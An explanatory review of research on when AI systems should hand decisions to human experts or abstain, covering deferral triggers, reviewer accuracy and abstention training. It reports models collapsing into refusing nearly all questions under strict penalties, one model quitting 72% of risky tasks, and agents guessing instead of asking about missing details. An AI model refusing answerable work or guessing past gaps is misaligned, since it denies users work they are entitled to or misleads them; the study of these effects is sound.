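*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested a distance trigger in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. A novice program learned one set of tasks and then faced altered ones, such as mazes of a different size. At every step, a rule decided whether the novice or a simulated expert would act, and each step by the expert carried a penalty. One rule called the expert when the state was far from the center of the training states in a learned representation. Others called the expert when the novice had low confidence in its next action.

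The confidence rules clearly beat the distance rule in 10 of the 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and calling the expert at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more elaborate methods in several. Rules trained with access to the expert and the altered tasks did much better in 10 environments, so better timing was possible. The result is evidence against this particular distance score, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes, since a failed game starts again.

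*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a trigger based on predicted success. As an agent works, it updates its estimated chance of finishing the task correctly, and it hands over to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. The benefit depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. Image classifiers tend to be overconfident about isolated cases, so such an agent might fail to ask for help when comparable cases are scarcest.

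### What prompts language model agents to ask

Most tests of language model agents concern faulty instructions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) modified 300 database and software tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, making three to five necessary details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, and had to resolve every faulty detail to pass. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

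| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The agents usually guessed instead of asking, and many of the questions they asked were irrelevant. But more comparable cases would not have supplied the missing information. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An agent that had seen thousands of racing databases would still need to ask what this user meant. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference that only the user can answer.

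The timing of the check also matters. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A trigger that examines only the request would miss most of the gaps. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by checking again at every step.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and hold back on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. An agent that chose at random whether to act would score at most 25%. The eight kinds of reason to hold back included missing details, failed tools and conflicting evidence, but not unfamiliarity.

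Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, asks questions more than twice as often in real use on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Its most common reason for asking, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Demanding tasks may also be rarer, so we can't tell from these data whether unfamiliarity itself prompts the questions.

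Instructions can make agents more cautious. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with incomplete instructions. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but it quit 72% of the tasks. Its helpfulness hardly changed because it was already only about 1 out of 3, so quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more on ordinary tasks.

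One of the four conditions for quitting, not knowing enough to judge whether an action might do harm, is close to unfamiliarity. The models received all four conditions together, so the separate effect of this one is unknown. Measuring it would require tasks that have complete instructions and differ only in how many similar tasks the model has seen. None of these experiments on language models used such tasks.

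## Whether the person does better on the cases handed over

Any system that hands its rarest cases to a person, as Plaut and colleagues' agent does, depends on how good that person's decisions are. A high scarcity score suggests that the AI may be wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether a surveyor or a doctor would be right.

### When deferral pays

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and asking a person costs k. For a case x, deferring has the lower expected loss when

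AI's error rate on x > person's error rate on x + k.

Suppose a valuation site gets 30% of windmills wrong. The table shows the expected loss from 100 windmills, counted in wrong valuations, for a good surveyor and a poor one.

| Who values the 100 windmills | Surveyor errs on 20% | Surveyor errs on 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site | 30 | 30 |
| The surveyor, if asking costs 0.05 | 25 | 45 |
| The surveyor, if asking costs 0.15 | 35 | 55 |

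Deferring to the good surveyor is worthwhile only at the lower price. At the higher price, 0.15, the site should value the windmills itself even though the surveyor is better at it. Deferring to the poor surveyor gives a worse result at any price. The scarcity score is the same for both surveyors and at every price, because it depends only on the site's records.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves that this is the special case of deferral in which the person has the same expected loss on every case. That is an odd assumption for rare cases, because the person has seen few of them too. Few windmills sell, for example, so a surveyor has little experience of valuing them. As comparable cases run out, the AI's error rate and the person's probably both rise, and deferral helps only where the AI's is higher than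 the person's.

Much of the research on deferral assumes that the person will do better on the cases handed over. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, pass a question from a small language model to a larger one and finally to a human expert. They assume that the expert is always right when the models abstain. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the trained system tended to hand over every case when the simulated people made no mistakes and the penalty for asking was below 0.05.

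### Learning who is more likely to be right

Madras and colleagues proposed that a model should learn from data how its performance compares with the person's, and called this learning to defer. Training counts the model's loss on cases the model answers and the person's loss on cases it passes on. The model therefore learns to pass on the cases where the person does better, which may not be the ones where the model is least sure. In their example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

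*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "defer" to the labels a network can choose. Each training record contains a case, its true label and the person's decision. Training rewards the network for putting probability on the true label and, if the person was right, on "defer" as well. Suppose the most likely label is correct with probability p and the person is right with probability h. With unlimited data, the network assigns probability p/(1 + h) to that label and h/(1 + h) to "defer".

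If p is 0.7 and h is 0.8, the share for answering is 0.39 and the share for deferring is 0.44, so the network defers. If h is 0.6, the shares are 0.44 and 0.38, so it answers. The network defers when h is at least as large as p, which is the condition above with k set to zero. Mozannar and Sontag note that a penalty for asking is easy to add.

Training both parts together lets a model with limited capacity concentrate on cases where the person is weak. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) warns that the model may then neglect the cases it is likely to hand over. A site's model trained this way might become worse at valuing windmills because a surveyor usually handles them, and the site would then lack a reliable valuation when the surveyor was away.

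Estimating h for a rare case is harder. Suppose the site has records of a surveyor valuing five windmills, with one error. The chance of exactly one error in five is 41% if the surveyor errs on 20% of windmills, and 26% if the surveyor errs on 40%. The record is therefore only slightly stronger evidence for the lower rate, although whether the site should defer at all depends on which rate is right. The site's own error rate on windmills is just as uncertain.

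Pearson points out that human records are also unrepresentative of the whole caseload, because people usually decide only the cases where a model had low confidence. When there are several experts, the usual methods need every expert's decision on every training case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reduces this burden with a method that uses conformal prediction to narrow a case down to a few plausible labels, then chooses the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. In experiments on small photographs and skin lesions, the method needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled cases per expert. It could help with an unusual lesion if the expert has often told the same two diagnoses apart in ordinary lesions, though that skill may not carry over.

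Pearson's remedy for unfamiliar cases is to score, from 0 to 1, how densely past cases surround the new one. As the score falls, the system moves its estimate of each expert's chance of being right toward that expert's average accuracy. For example, suppose the model predicts that an analyst has a 60% chance of being right on an unfamiliar transaction, the analyst's average accuracy is 90%, and the density score is 0.1. Blending the two percentages on the log-odds scale, as Pearson does, gives 88%.

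This avoids trusting a prediction that has no data behind it. But it assumes instead that the analyst is about as good on unfamiliar transactions as on ordinary ones, which is what is in doubt. Pearson's second method makes a similar assumption and sends cases that resemble no known class straight to a person. Pearson tested both methods on bank fraud data and found that they beat existing ones, especially when the data changed. The tests used simulated experts, so the results can't show how well real analysts handle a new kind of fraud.

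### What a person can add

The best argument for deferring is that a person may know something the AI doesn't. Anyone who sees Professor Glotz's broken leg will predict a Friday at home, whatever the table of past Fridays shows. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by letting the expert see information that the model lacks, for instance because of privacy rules.

The broken-leg example gives little direct support to a scarcity trigger. An ordinary Friday has many comparable cases, so the trigger wouldn't fire, and the person who knows about the leg would have to step in unasked. The argument supports handing over rare cases only if facts like the broken leg matter more often in rare cases than in common ones. That seems likely for windmills, since the price could depend on the condition of the sails or on whether the council will allow another bedroom, and a form designed for terraced houses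 has no field for either.

A person can also gather more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to get for that expert. It proves that getting the information is worthwhile exactly when it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than the penalty for getting it. Suppose the poor surveyor errs on 40% of windmills from photographs but only 20% after a visit, and the visit adds 0.03 to the 0.05 penalty for asking. The total falls from 0.45 to 0.28, below the site's 0.30. Whether deferral is worthwhile can therefore depend on how much time and access the person gets.

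But the extra information has to be right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* also studied systems that first identify features, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then use them to infer the species. Asking people about the features brought no advantage when those people could get the features wrong.

Finally, Pearson notes that many organizations prefer or require an expert to review unfamiliar cases so that someone can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. This may be a good reason to involve a person even when the AI is more accurate. But taking responsibility for a valuation doesn't make it more accurate, so an organization that defers for accountability should know how many extra errors it is accepting.

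### When human judgment is unreliable

Experts often feel that they know what an unusual case calls for. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it should be trusted only when the environment contains regular cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions. A surveyor who has valued two windmills in thirty years doesn't meet the second because, like the site, the surveyor has had too few comparable cases.

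However, a careful surveyor can work out what the land would fetch, what the conversion cost and how much a buyer would pay for the view, instead of relying on intuition. This resembles the route planner that deduced the cost of a road it had never used. It makes sense to prefer a person who reasons this way over one who answers from a general impression, but a deferral system that receives only the final figure can't distinguish between them.

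Field studies of people who overrule statistical advice are mostly discouraging. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants and found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

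These results don't transfer directly to a scarcity trigger, which hands over cases because the tool had few similar ones to learn from. In the studies, the tools had data on large numbers of similar people, and the judges and managers chose which recommendations to reject. The studies still undermine the general presumption that a person's view improves on a statistical one, and the spread among judges suggests that who receives the case matters a great deal.

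### Microsoft's comparison with physicians

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, choose tests and debate the results. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for a group of physicians.

Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Better Than Doctors*, adds that there were 304 cases and that the physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and internet searches. Without them, physicians were right on 22%. In an earlier version of the comparison, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British generalists worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. They correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, against 85% for the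 AI. References helped, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap between physicians and the AI.

If a hospital used these physicians as its backup and handed over every hard case, its error rate on them would rise from 17% to 64%. A trigger could still reduce errors by handing over only some of the cases. But if the physicians are right 36% of the time on whichever cases they get, deferral helps only where the AI is wrong more than 64% of the time, nearly four times its average error rate, even if deferring takes no extra time or money. If a trigger fired on every unusual case, the AI's error rate on those cases would be far below 64%.

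If the trigger handed over all of the AI's mistakes and nothing else, and physicians got 36% of them right, total accuracy would rise from 83% to 89%. Physicians might do better than 36% on these cases if they catch what the AI overlooks, or worse if the same misleading symptoms fool them too. Finding out requires comparing their answers with the AI's case by case, because overall averages don't show whether they make the same mistakes.

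Park reports TechCrunch's objection that the study's physicians were internists or general practitioners, while hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. This limits what the study shows about hospitals, because a sensible trigger would send a strange rash to a dermatologist. The study is still a serious warning for a clinic whose only available reviewer is a generalist.

A case can be hard even when it has many precedents. A disease that most doctors never see may have hundreds of published case reports, and a language model may have learned from many of them. Scarcity therefore depends on who is deciding, and a case can be almost unprecedented for the physician but fairly well documented for the AI. A trigger that counted similar patients in the hospital's own records would then hand the case to the party with less relevant experience. Bigan and Dufour's results on patient records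 are consistent with this, since language models often predicted well from only ten local patients.

The AI's lead over physicians was 33 percentage points on emergency cases (80% correct against 47%) and 47 points on the journal's cases. If people had a special advantage with unusual patients, one would expect the lead to be smaller on the journal's harder cases, but it was larger. However, the two sets differ in other ways. A journal case is carefully written and includes the important findings, which may be missing from the record of an ordinary admission.

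That difference matters for the broken-leg argument because every discoverable fact in a simulated case is already in the file, so a physician can't notice something that nobody wrote down. Park reports that Microsoft has started a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that uses real patients, which could give physicians back some of the advantage they lose in written cases. Until there are results, the existing figures are good evidence against assuming that a generalist will do better on a difficult case, but they don't show how well a specialist would do on an unprecedented one.

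### What happens to the reviewers

A person's error rate also depends on how many cases they receive. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. One incident can't show how quickly accuracy falls, but the paper reasonably concludes that the decision to defer should take account of the expert's current state. If the good surveyor's error rate climbs from 20% to 30% by late afternoon, a windmill that was worth handing over in the morning no longer is.

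Delays grow faster than the number of cases handed over. If a surveyor can handle ten cases a day on average, with requests arriving at random and some taking much longer than others, the standard queueing model gives an average time from request to answer of 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the number of requests per day. That average is half a day at eight requests a day and two days at 9.5. A slightly stricter trigger can therefore quadruple the delay. Unusual cases also tend to come in batches, as when a new type of fraud appears, and the queue is then longest when the AI is least reliable.

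When reviewers can't take every flagged case, the site should hand over the ones where they would make the most difference. Suppose there is time for one more visit today:

| Home | Site's error rate | Surveyor's error rate | Errors avoided per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windmill | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Terrace sold at auction | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| Houseboat | 25% | 5% | 20 |

A scarcity trigger would hand over the windmill, which has the fewest comparable sales, and a trigger based on the site's expected error would hand over the auction sale. The best case to hand over is the houseboat. Pearson, building on earlier work by Alves and others, makes this kind of choice for whole batches, using a program that assigns each case to the model or to one of the experts. The program maximizes the expected number of right decisions, given how many cases each expert can take. Its assignments are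 only as good as the estimated error rates, and those estimates are not very good for windmills and houseboats.

Reviewers could get better at unusual cases by seeing many of them. If several valuation sites send all their windmills to one surveyor, that surveyor may see more windmills in a year than other surveyors see in a career. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the surveyor will improve only if they later learn what the windmills sold for. They might also become less familiar with ordinary prices, which they need for valuing unusual homes, so it would probably help to send them an occasional terraced house.

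How well reviewers do also depends on what they are told. In a 2022 study, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues used conservation data and a system that handed some cases to people. They varied whether people knew that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People did significantly better when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. A likely reason is that the notice makes people more careful, while seeing a doubtful prediction pulls them toward the AI's mistake.

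The experiment didn't vary the reason given for deferring. A surveyor told that only two similar homes have sold might decide to visit, while one told that such homes vary widely in price might quote a range. If so, a scarcity score would have a practical advantage over a single confidence figure, but this hasn't been tested with rare cases.

### Testing the AI and the reviewers together

An organization ultimately needs to know how often the right decision comes out, whoever makes it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to evaluate the whole arrangement. Their formula for its reliability is

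R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the answer rate, a is the share of the AI's accepted answers that are right, and h is the share of handed-over cases that the reviewers get right. The procedure chooses a confidence threshold on one half of the test cases and freezes it. It then checks on the other half whether a 95% lower bound on R meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the arrangement to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target accuracy was 76%. The AI systems answered every question, but no human reviewers took part. Instead, the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and calculated how far that figure could fall before the arrangement missed its target.

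| System | Right without review | Cases sent to reviewers | Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | none |

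Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work because its confidence predicts its errors less well. GLM-5.2 hands over so few cases that even perfect reviewers could not raise its lower bound to 76%. No arrangement could exceed 90% accuracy overall, because the AI's accepted answers were never more than 90% accurate. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to reviewers.

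The last column of the table is the most useful here because it gives a figure about reviewers that someone can check. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases a policy hands over may be systematically harder than the rest, so reviewers who are right on 90% of all cases might do much worse on these. If they were right on only 60% of them, Sonnet 5's arrangement would drop to about 77%, and its lower bound would miss the target.

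Deferral could still be helping at that point. Assuming Sonnet 5 is about equally accurate on both halves of the cases, its figures imply that it would have been right on roughly 46% of the cases it handed over. Reviewers who are right on 60% of them would therefore do better than the AI, but the whole arrangement would still fall below its target. An organization has to check both whether the person beats the AI on these cases and whether the overall result is good enough.

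READY used each system's stated confidence, but the same procedure works with a scarcity score. The reviewers' accuracy must then be measured on rare cases. Eight reviewed cases without an error would establish with 95% confidence that reviewers exceed the 67.7% accuracy required for Sonnet 5, and 26 would establish that they exceed the 89% required for GPT-5.6-Luna. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would get eight in a row right only about one time in six, so establishing even the lower figure would usually take many more cases.

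## Training a model to defer when support is thin

Most of the triggers described so far control whether the model's answer is used without changing the model. A developer can also train the model to withhold answers. Supervised fine-tuning does this with examples that end in "I don't know", while reinforcement learning lets the model try many replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to report how likely it is to be right and apply a threshold to that figure.

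| Route | What decides whether to answer | What the developer needs | Changing the threshold later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed model with an outside trigger | A score and a threshold | Labelled calibration cases | Easy |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | The model | Examples that show when to abstain | New labels and retraining |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining | The model | Questions with checkable answers | Retraining with a new reward |
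| Trained confidence estimate | A threshold on the reported confidence | Questions with checkable answers | Easy |

If surveyors become cheaper, a valuation site should refer more homes to them. The site can do this quickly by adjusting a threshold, but without one it has to retrain its model.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is q, answering earns q − p(1 − q) on average. This is above zero when

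q > p/(1 + p).

With a penalty of p = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule with c = 1/(1 + p), so if a surveyor costs a fifth as much as a wrong valuation, p should be 4. *TruthRL* (2025), a widely used version of the method, sets p to 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

The reward depends on errors, so scarcity affects the decision only by making errors more likely. With p = 3, a site that values 60% of auction sales correctly should decline them, even though it has hundreds of comparable sales. If it values 80% of windmills correctly, it should value them even if it has seen only two.

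Simply telling a model about the penalty for a wrong answer has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned 11 leading models that a wrong answer could lose up to 100 points. At a 100-point penalty, a model should be 99% sure before answering. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Training worked better. A small model trained on logic puzzles with penalties between 1 and 5 for errors got under 2% of the puzzles wrong, compared with about 15% when errors carried no penalty. It abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. On difficult mathematics problems, a larger model trained with a penalty of 10 cut its wrong answers from 11.4% of problems to 2.75%, but its right answers also fell, from 88.6% to about 63%. Per 100 problems, it lost roughly 26 points by giving fewer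 right answers and saved 86 by making fewer errors, a good trade for anyone who minds an error ten times as much as they value a right answer.

When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty to 20 on the puzzles, the model abstained on all of them.

### Collapse into refusal

A model that answers nothing scores zero, which beats answering everything if its average accuracy is below the threshold. Answering only the easier questions would score higher still, but training can fail to find that solution. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that begins by answering nearly everything loses points on average, so training makes it less likely to answer. Because the same parameters govern all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer the ones it answers well. As answers become rare, the model has fewer rewards to show which answers were worth giving.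 Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model's original behavior, but its effect shrinks in step with the number of answers.

Che and colleagues tested this on 500 questions that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they ignored the rewards from questions that the model usually got wrong, and the probability stayed at 1.000. The probability also collapsed in a model with 7 billion parameters, but that model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

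One popular training algorithm also distorts the penalty by rescaling rewards within each group of sampled replies. When a group contains only one attempted answer, the size of the penalty cancels out. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar boundary on grade-school mathematics, using a model that was right 70% of the time before training. At that accuracy, answering everything beats abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 2.3 (0.7/0.3). No run below that threshold ended in collapse, but when the reward was strict enough, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems. They suggest starting with a generous reward for attempts and tightening it once accuracy has improved, which helped in their experiments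 on logical deduction.

Adding many rare cases to train a model on scarcity lowers the model's average accuracy on the training questions, which makes collapse more likely. Starting generously may not help much, because practice can't teach a model facts that its training text never contained.

### The default for unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" avoids this trap, but the labels have to go on the right questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed how much depends on them. For trivia questions, they measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the original model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model:

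- One copy saw the right answer to every question. The less familiar a test question was, the more often this copy gave a wrong answer.
- Another saw "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions. It abstained more often as test questions became less familiar.
- The last saw equally many "I don't know" labels, placed at random. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

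In a multiple-choice test, Kang and colleagues arranged the training data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model then tended to answer B or C on unfamiliar test questions. They argue that a model has difficulty learning an unfamiliar fact from a single example, but can reduce its training error by learning what sort of reply such questions usually get. It then gives that reply to any question that seems unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A model that earned 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also earned −3, but abstained if abstaining earned 0.

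This suggests that a developer could keep the answers to well-supported training questions and replace the others with a reply such as "I have too few comparable cases". If the explanation is right, the model would then give that reply by default to thinly supported questions. But the experiments treated a question as unfamiliar when the model answered it wrongly, so hard questions about well-documented subjects could also count as unfamiliar. The test questions also came from the same source as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the default carries over to new subjects.

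*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines the labels by sampling five answers to each training question and adding an "I don't know" marker only if all five are wrong. Compared with R-Tuning, an earlier method that divides questions into known and unknown, this reduced the share of right answers that carried a needless marker from 75% to 22% on medical questions and from 44% to 4% on science questions. Five samples are still few, since a model that gets a question right one time in five has about a one in three chance of getting all five wrong.

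Variety in the training data also matters. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports that training an abstention detector on two sources of questions, with the same total number of examples, cut needless abstentions on a third source from 27% to 10%.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, labels questions by a different standard. A question keeps its answer if public sources reliably answer it, and is otherwise labeled "I don't know". A question about a fact that one obscure page states clearly can therefore keep its answer, so these labels teach the model whether a reliable answer exists, not how much support the model has for it.

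### Training the decision to delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) come closest to training deferral itself. Their models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The researchers had each model attempt every training problem five times. They labelled a mathematics problem "self-solve" if the model succeeded at least once, and a multiple-choice science question if it succeeded at least three times.

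Fine-tuning on the bare labels cut the models' performance to an average of 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning left performance intact, using a reward of +1 when the model's decision matched the label and −1 when it didn't. This reward avoids one cause of collapse, because the model loses a point for delegating a problem it could have solved.

The models' decisions to delegate reflected more than the general difficulty of the problems. On 722 programming problems, the decisions were related to the model's own success rate even after controlling for the success rate of an unrelated model. They also beat a rule that delegated the same number of problems by selecting the ones the unrelated model failed most often. The models had trained only on mathematics or science, so some of the skill had transferred to programming.

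Yang and colleagues don't test whether the trained decision to defer transfers to rare subjects. For one model on mathematics, it scored 0.80 on a scale that balances the two kinds of mistake, compared with 0.78 for sampling five answers and checking for agreement. The trained decision takes much less computation because it doesn't require sampling answers, but the two methods may measure much the same thing.

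### Predicting its own accuracy

Training a model to estimate its confidence requires a reward that is highest when the model reports that confidence honestly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give a model that reports confidence c a reward of 2c − c² if its answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c = q. Training with this reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The share of all errors that came from answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

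Such a model reports its confidence with every answer, so it keeps getting the feedback that a model stuck in refusal no longer gets. Che and colleagues therefore recommend this approach, and recommend applying the threshold only when the system is in use.

These averages don't show what the model has learned to detect. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied this by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They trained the models on about 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest, with whole topics, such as ophthalmology, appearing only in the test.

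The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of that gain may come from a change of method, since the models stated their confidence in words before training, while a probe read it from their activations afterward.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained estimates with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options have equal shares. If a model gives 90% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly, its consistency is about 0.69 whether or not that option is right, but its accuracy is 90% if the option is right and 3% if it is wrong.

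On the arithmetic test topic, which was very similar to the training topics, the estimates mostly followed true accuracy. One model's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics that were new to it, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and its estimates were far too high for many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option.

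The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from the 100 nearest training questions. For all five training sets, the estimates were closer to true accuracy near the training questions and moved toward mere consistency as the distance grew. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models began to track consistency early in training. They began to track accuracy later, and only near the training questions.

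Yax and colleagues suggest that, on questions similar to those it was trained on, a model has learned how well it does on particular topics, as an outside observer could. Its estimate rests on comparable cases, the earlier questions on which training showed how well it did. The learned signal is therefore weakest where comparable cases are scarce, which is where a scarcity trigger is needed. On questions unlike those in training, the model can still detect that it is wavering between answers, but not that it is consistently wrong. A model that prices every windmill as a large detached house would look consistent and therefore confident.

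This study measured each question's distance from the questions used for confidence training, not from the model's original training text. Some distant questions may concern subjects that were common in that text, so the result doesn't directly measure confidence on rare subjects. But a subject that is rare in the original training text will probably be rare among the confidence questions too. The study also used only small models that answered without reasoning, and the confidence of larger models might track accuracy at greater distances.

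### Better answers or better abstention

Models trained to abstain often make fewer errors than the same models with an outside trigger. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked where this advantage comes from. They compared methods at the same answer rate, where a method can lower the error rate only by producing fewer wrong answers in the first place or by choosing better which answers to withhold.

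For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an outside trigger withholds 300 answers, of which 250 are wrong. That leaves 150 errors among 700 answers, or 21%. Now suppose a trained model withholds answers equally well but has also learned to correct 35 of those 150 errors. Its error rate is 16%, which makes it look better at abstaining, although the improvement comes entirely from the corrected answers.

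Zhang and colleagues largely found this across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for an outside trigger that sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning. It was only 59.5% for a simpler confidence score, so comparing abstention training with a weak trigger overstates its benefit. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

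They therefore trained models only to answer accurately and used a separate trigger to decide when to abstain. With a probe as the trigger, the error rate among answered questions was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's at the same answer rate. It was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons.

TruthRL's answer rate was also hard to control. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 should move its threshold for answering from 25% to 75%, but in eight of nine settings the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points.

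Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with one model, Qwen3-14B, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published the same month. They trained a separate selector to judge whether the model's answers were right. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

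They also varied the reinforcement learning in three ways to try to improve the model's own decisions. None had a clear effect, and the results differed in direction between repeated runs. One likely difficulty is that the algorithm compares replies to the same question. If all eight sampled replies give an answer rather than abstain, a stricter threshold lowers their rewards equally, and the model doesn't learn when to abstain. The runs were small, with 504 training questions each, so they are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

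The selector did less well on a second set of questions, for which Terven and colleagues had not recalibrated it. It scored slightly below the zero it would have earned by abstaining on every question. Together with the findings of Yax and colleagues, this suggests that any learned judgment about when to answer needs to be rechecked on each new kind of case.

Neither October study sorts its questions by support, so a trained model might still abstain better on rare subjects. But for now a trigger outside the model is the better starting point, because it can use a count of comparable cases that the model can't access.

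### A proposal for training on scarcity itself

All these methods teach a model from its successes and failures, or from whether a question can be answered. A developer who controls the training text could instead teach the model from how much support each question has in that text. The following recipe is a proposal that none of the studies above tests.

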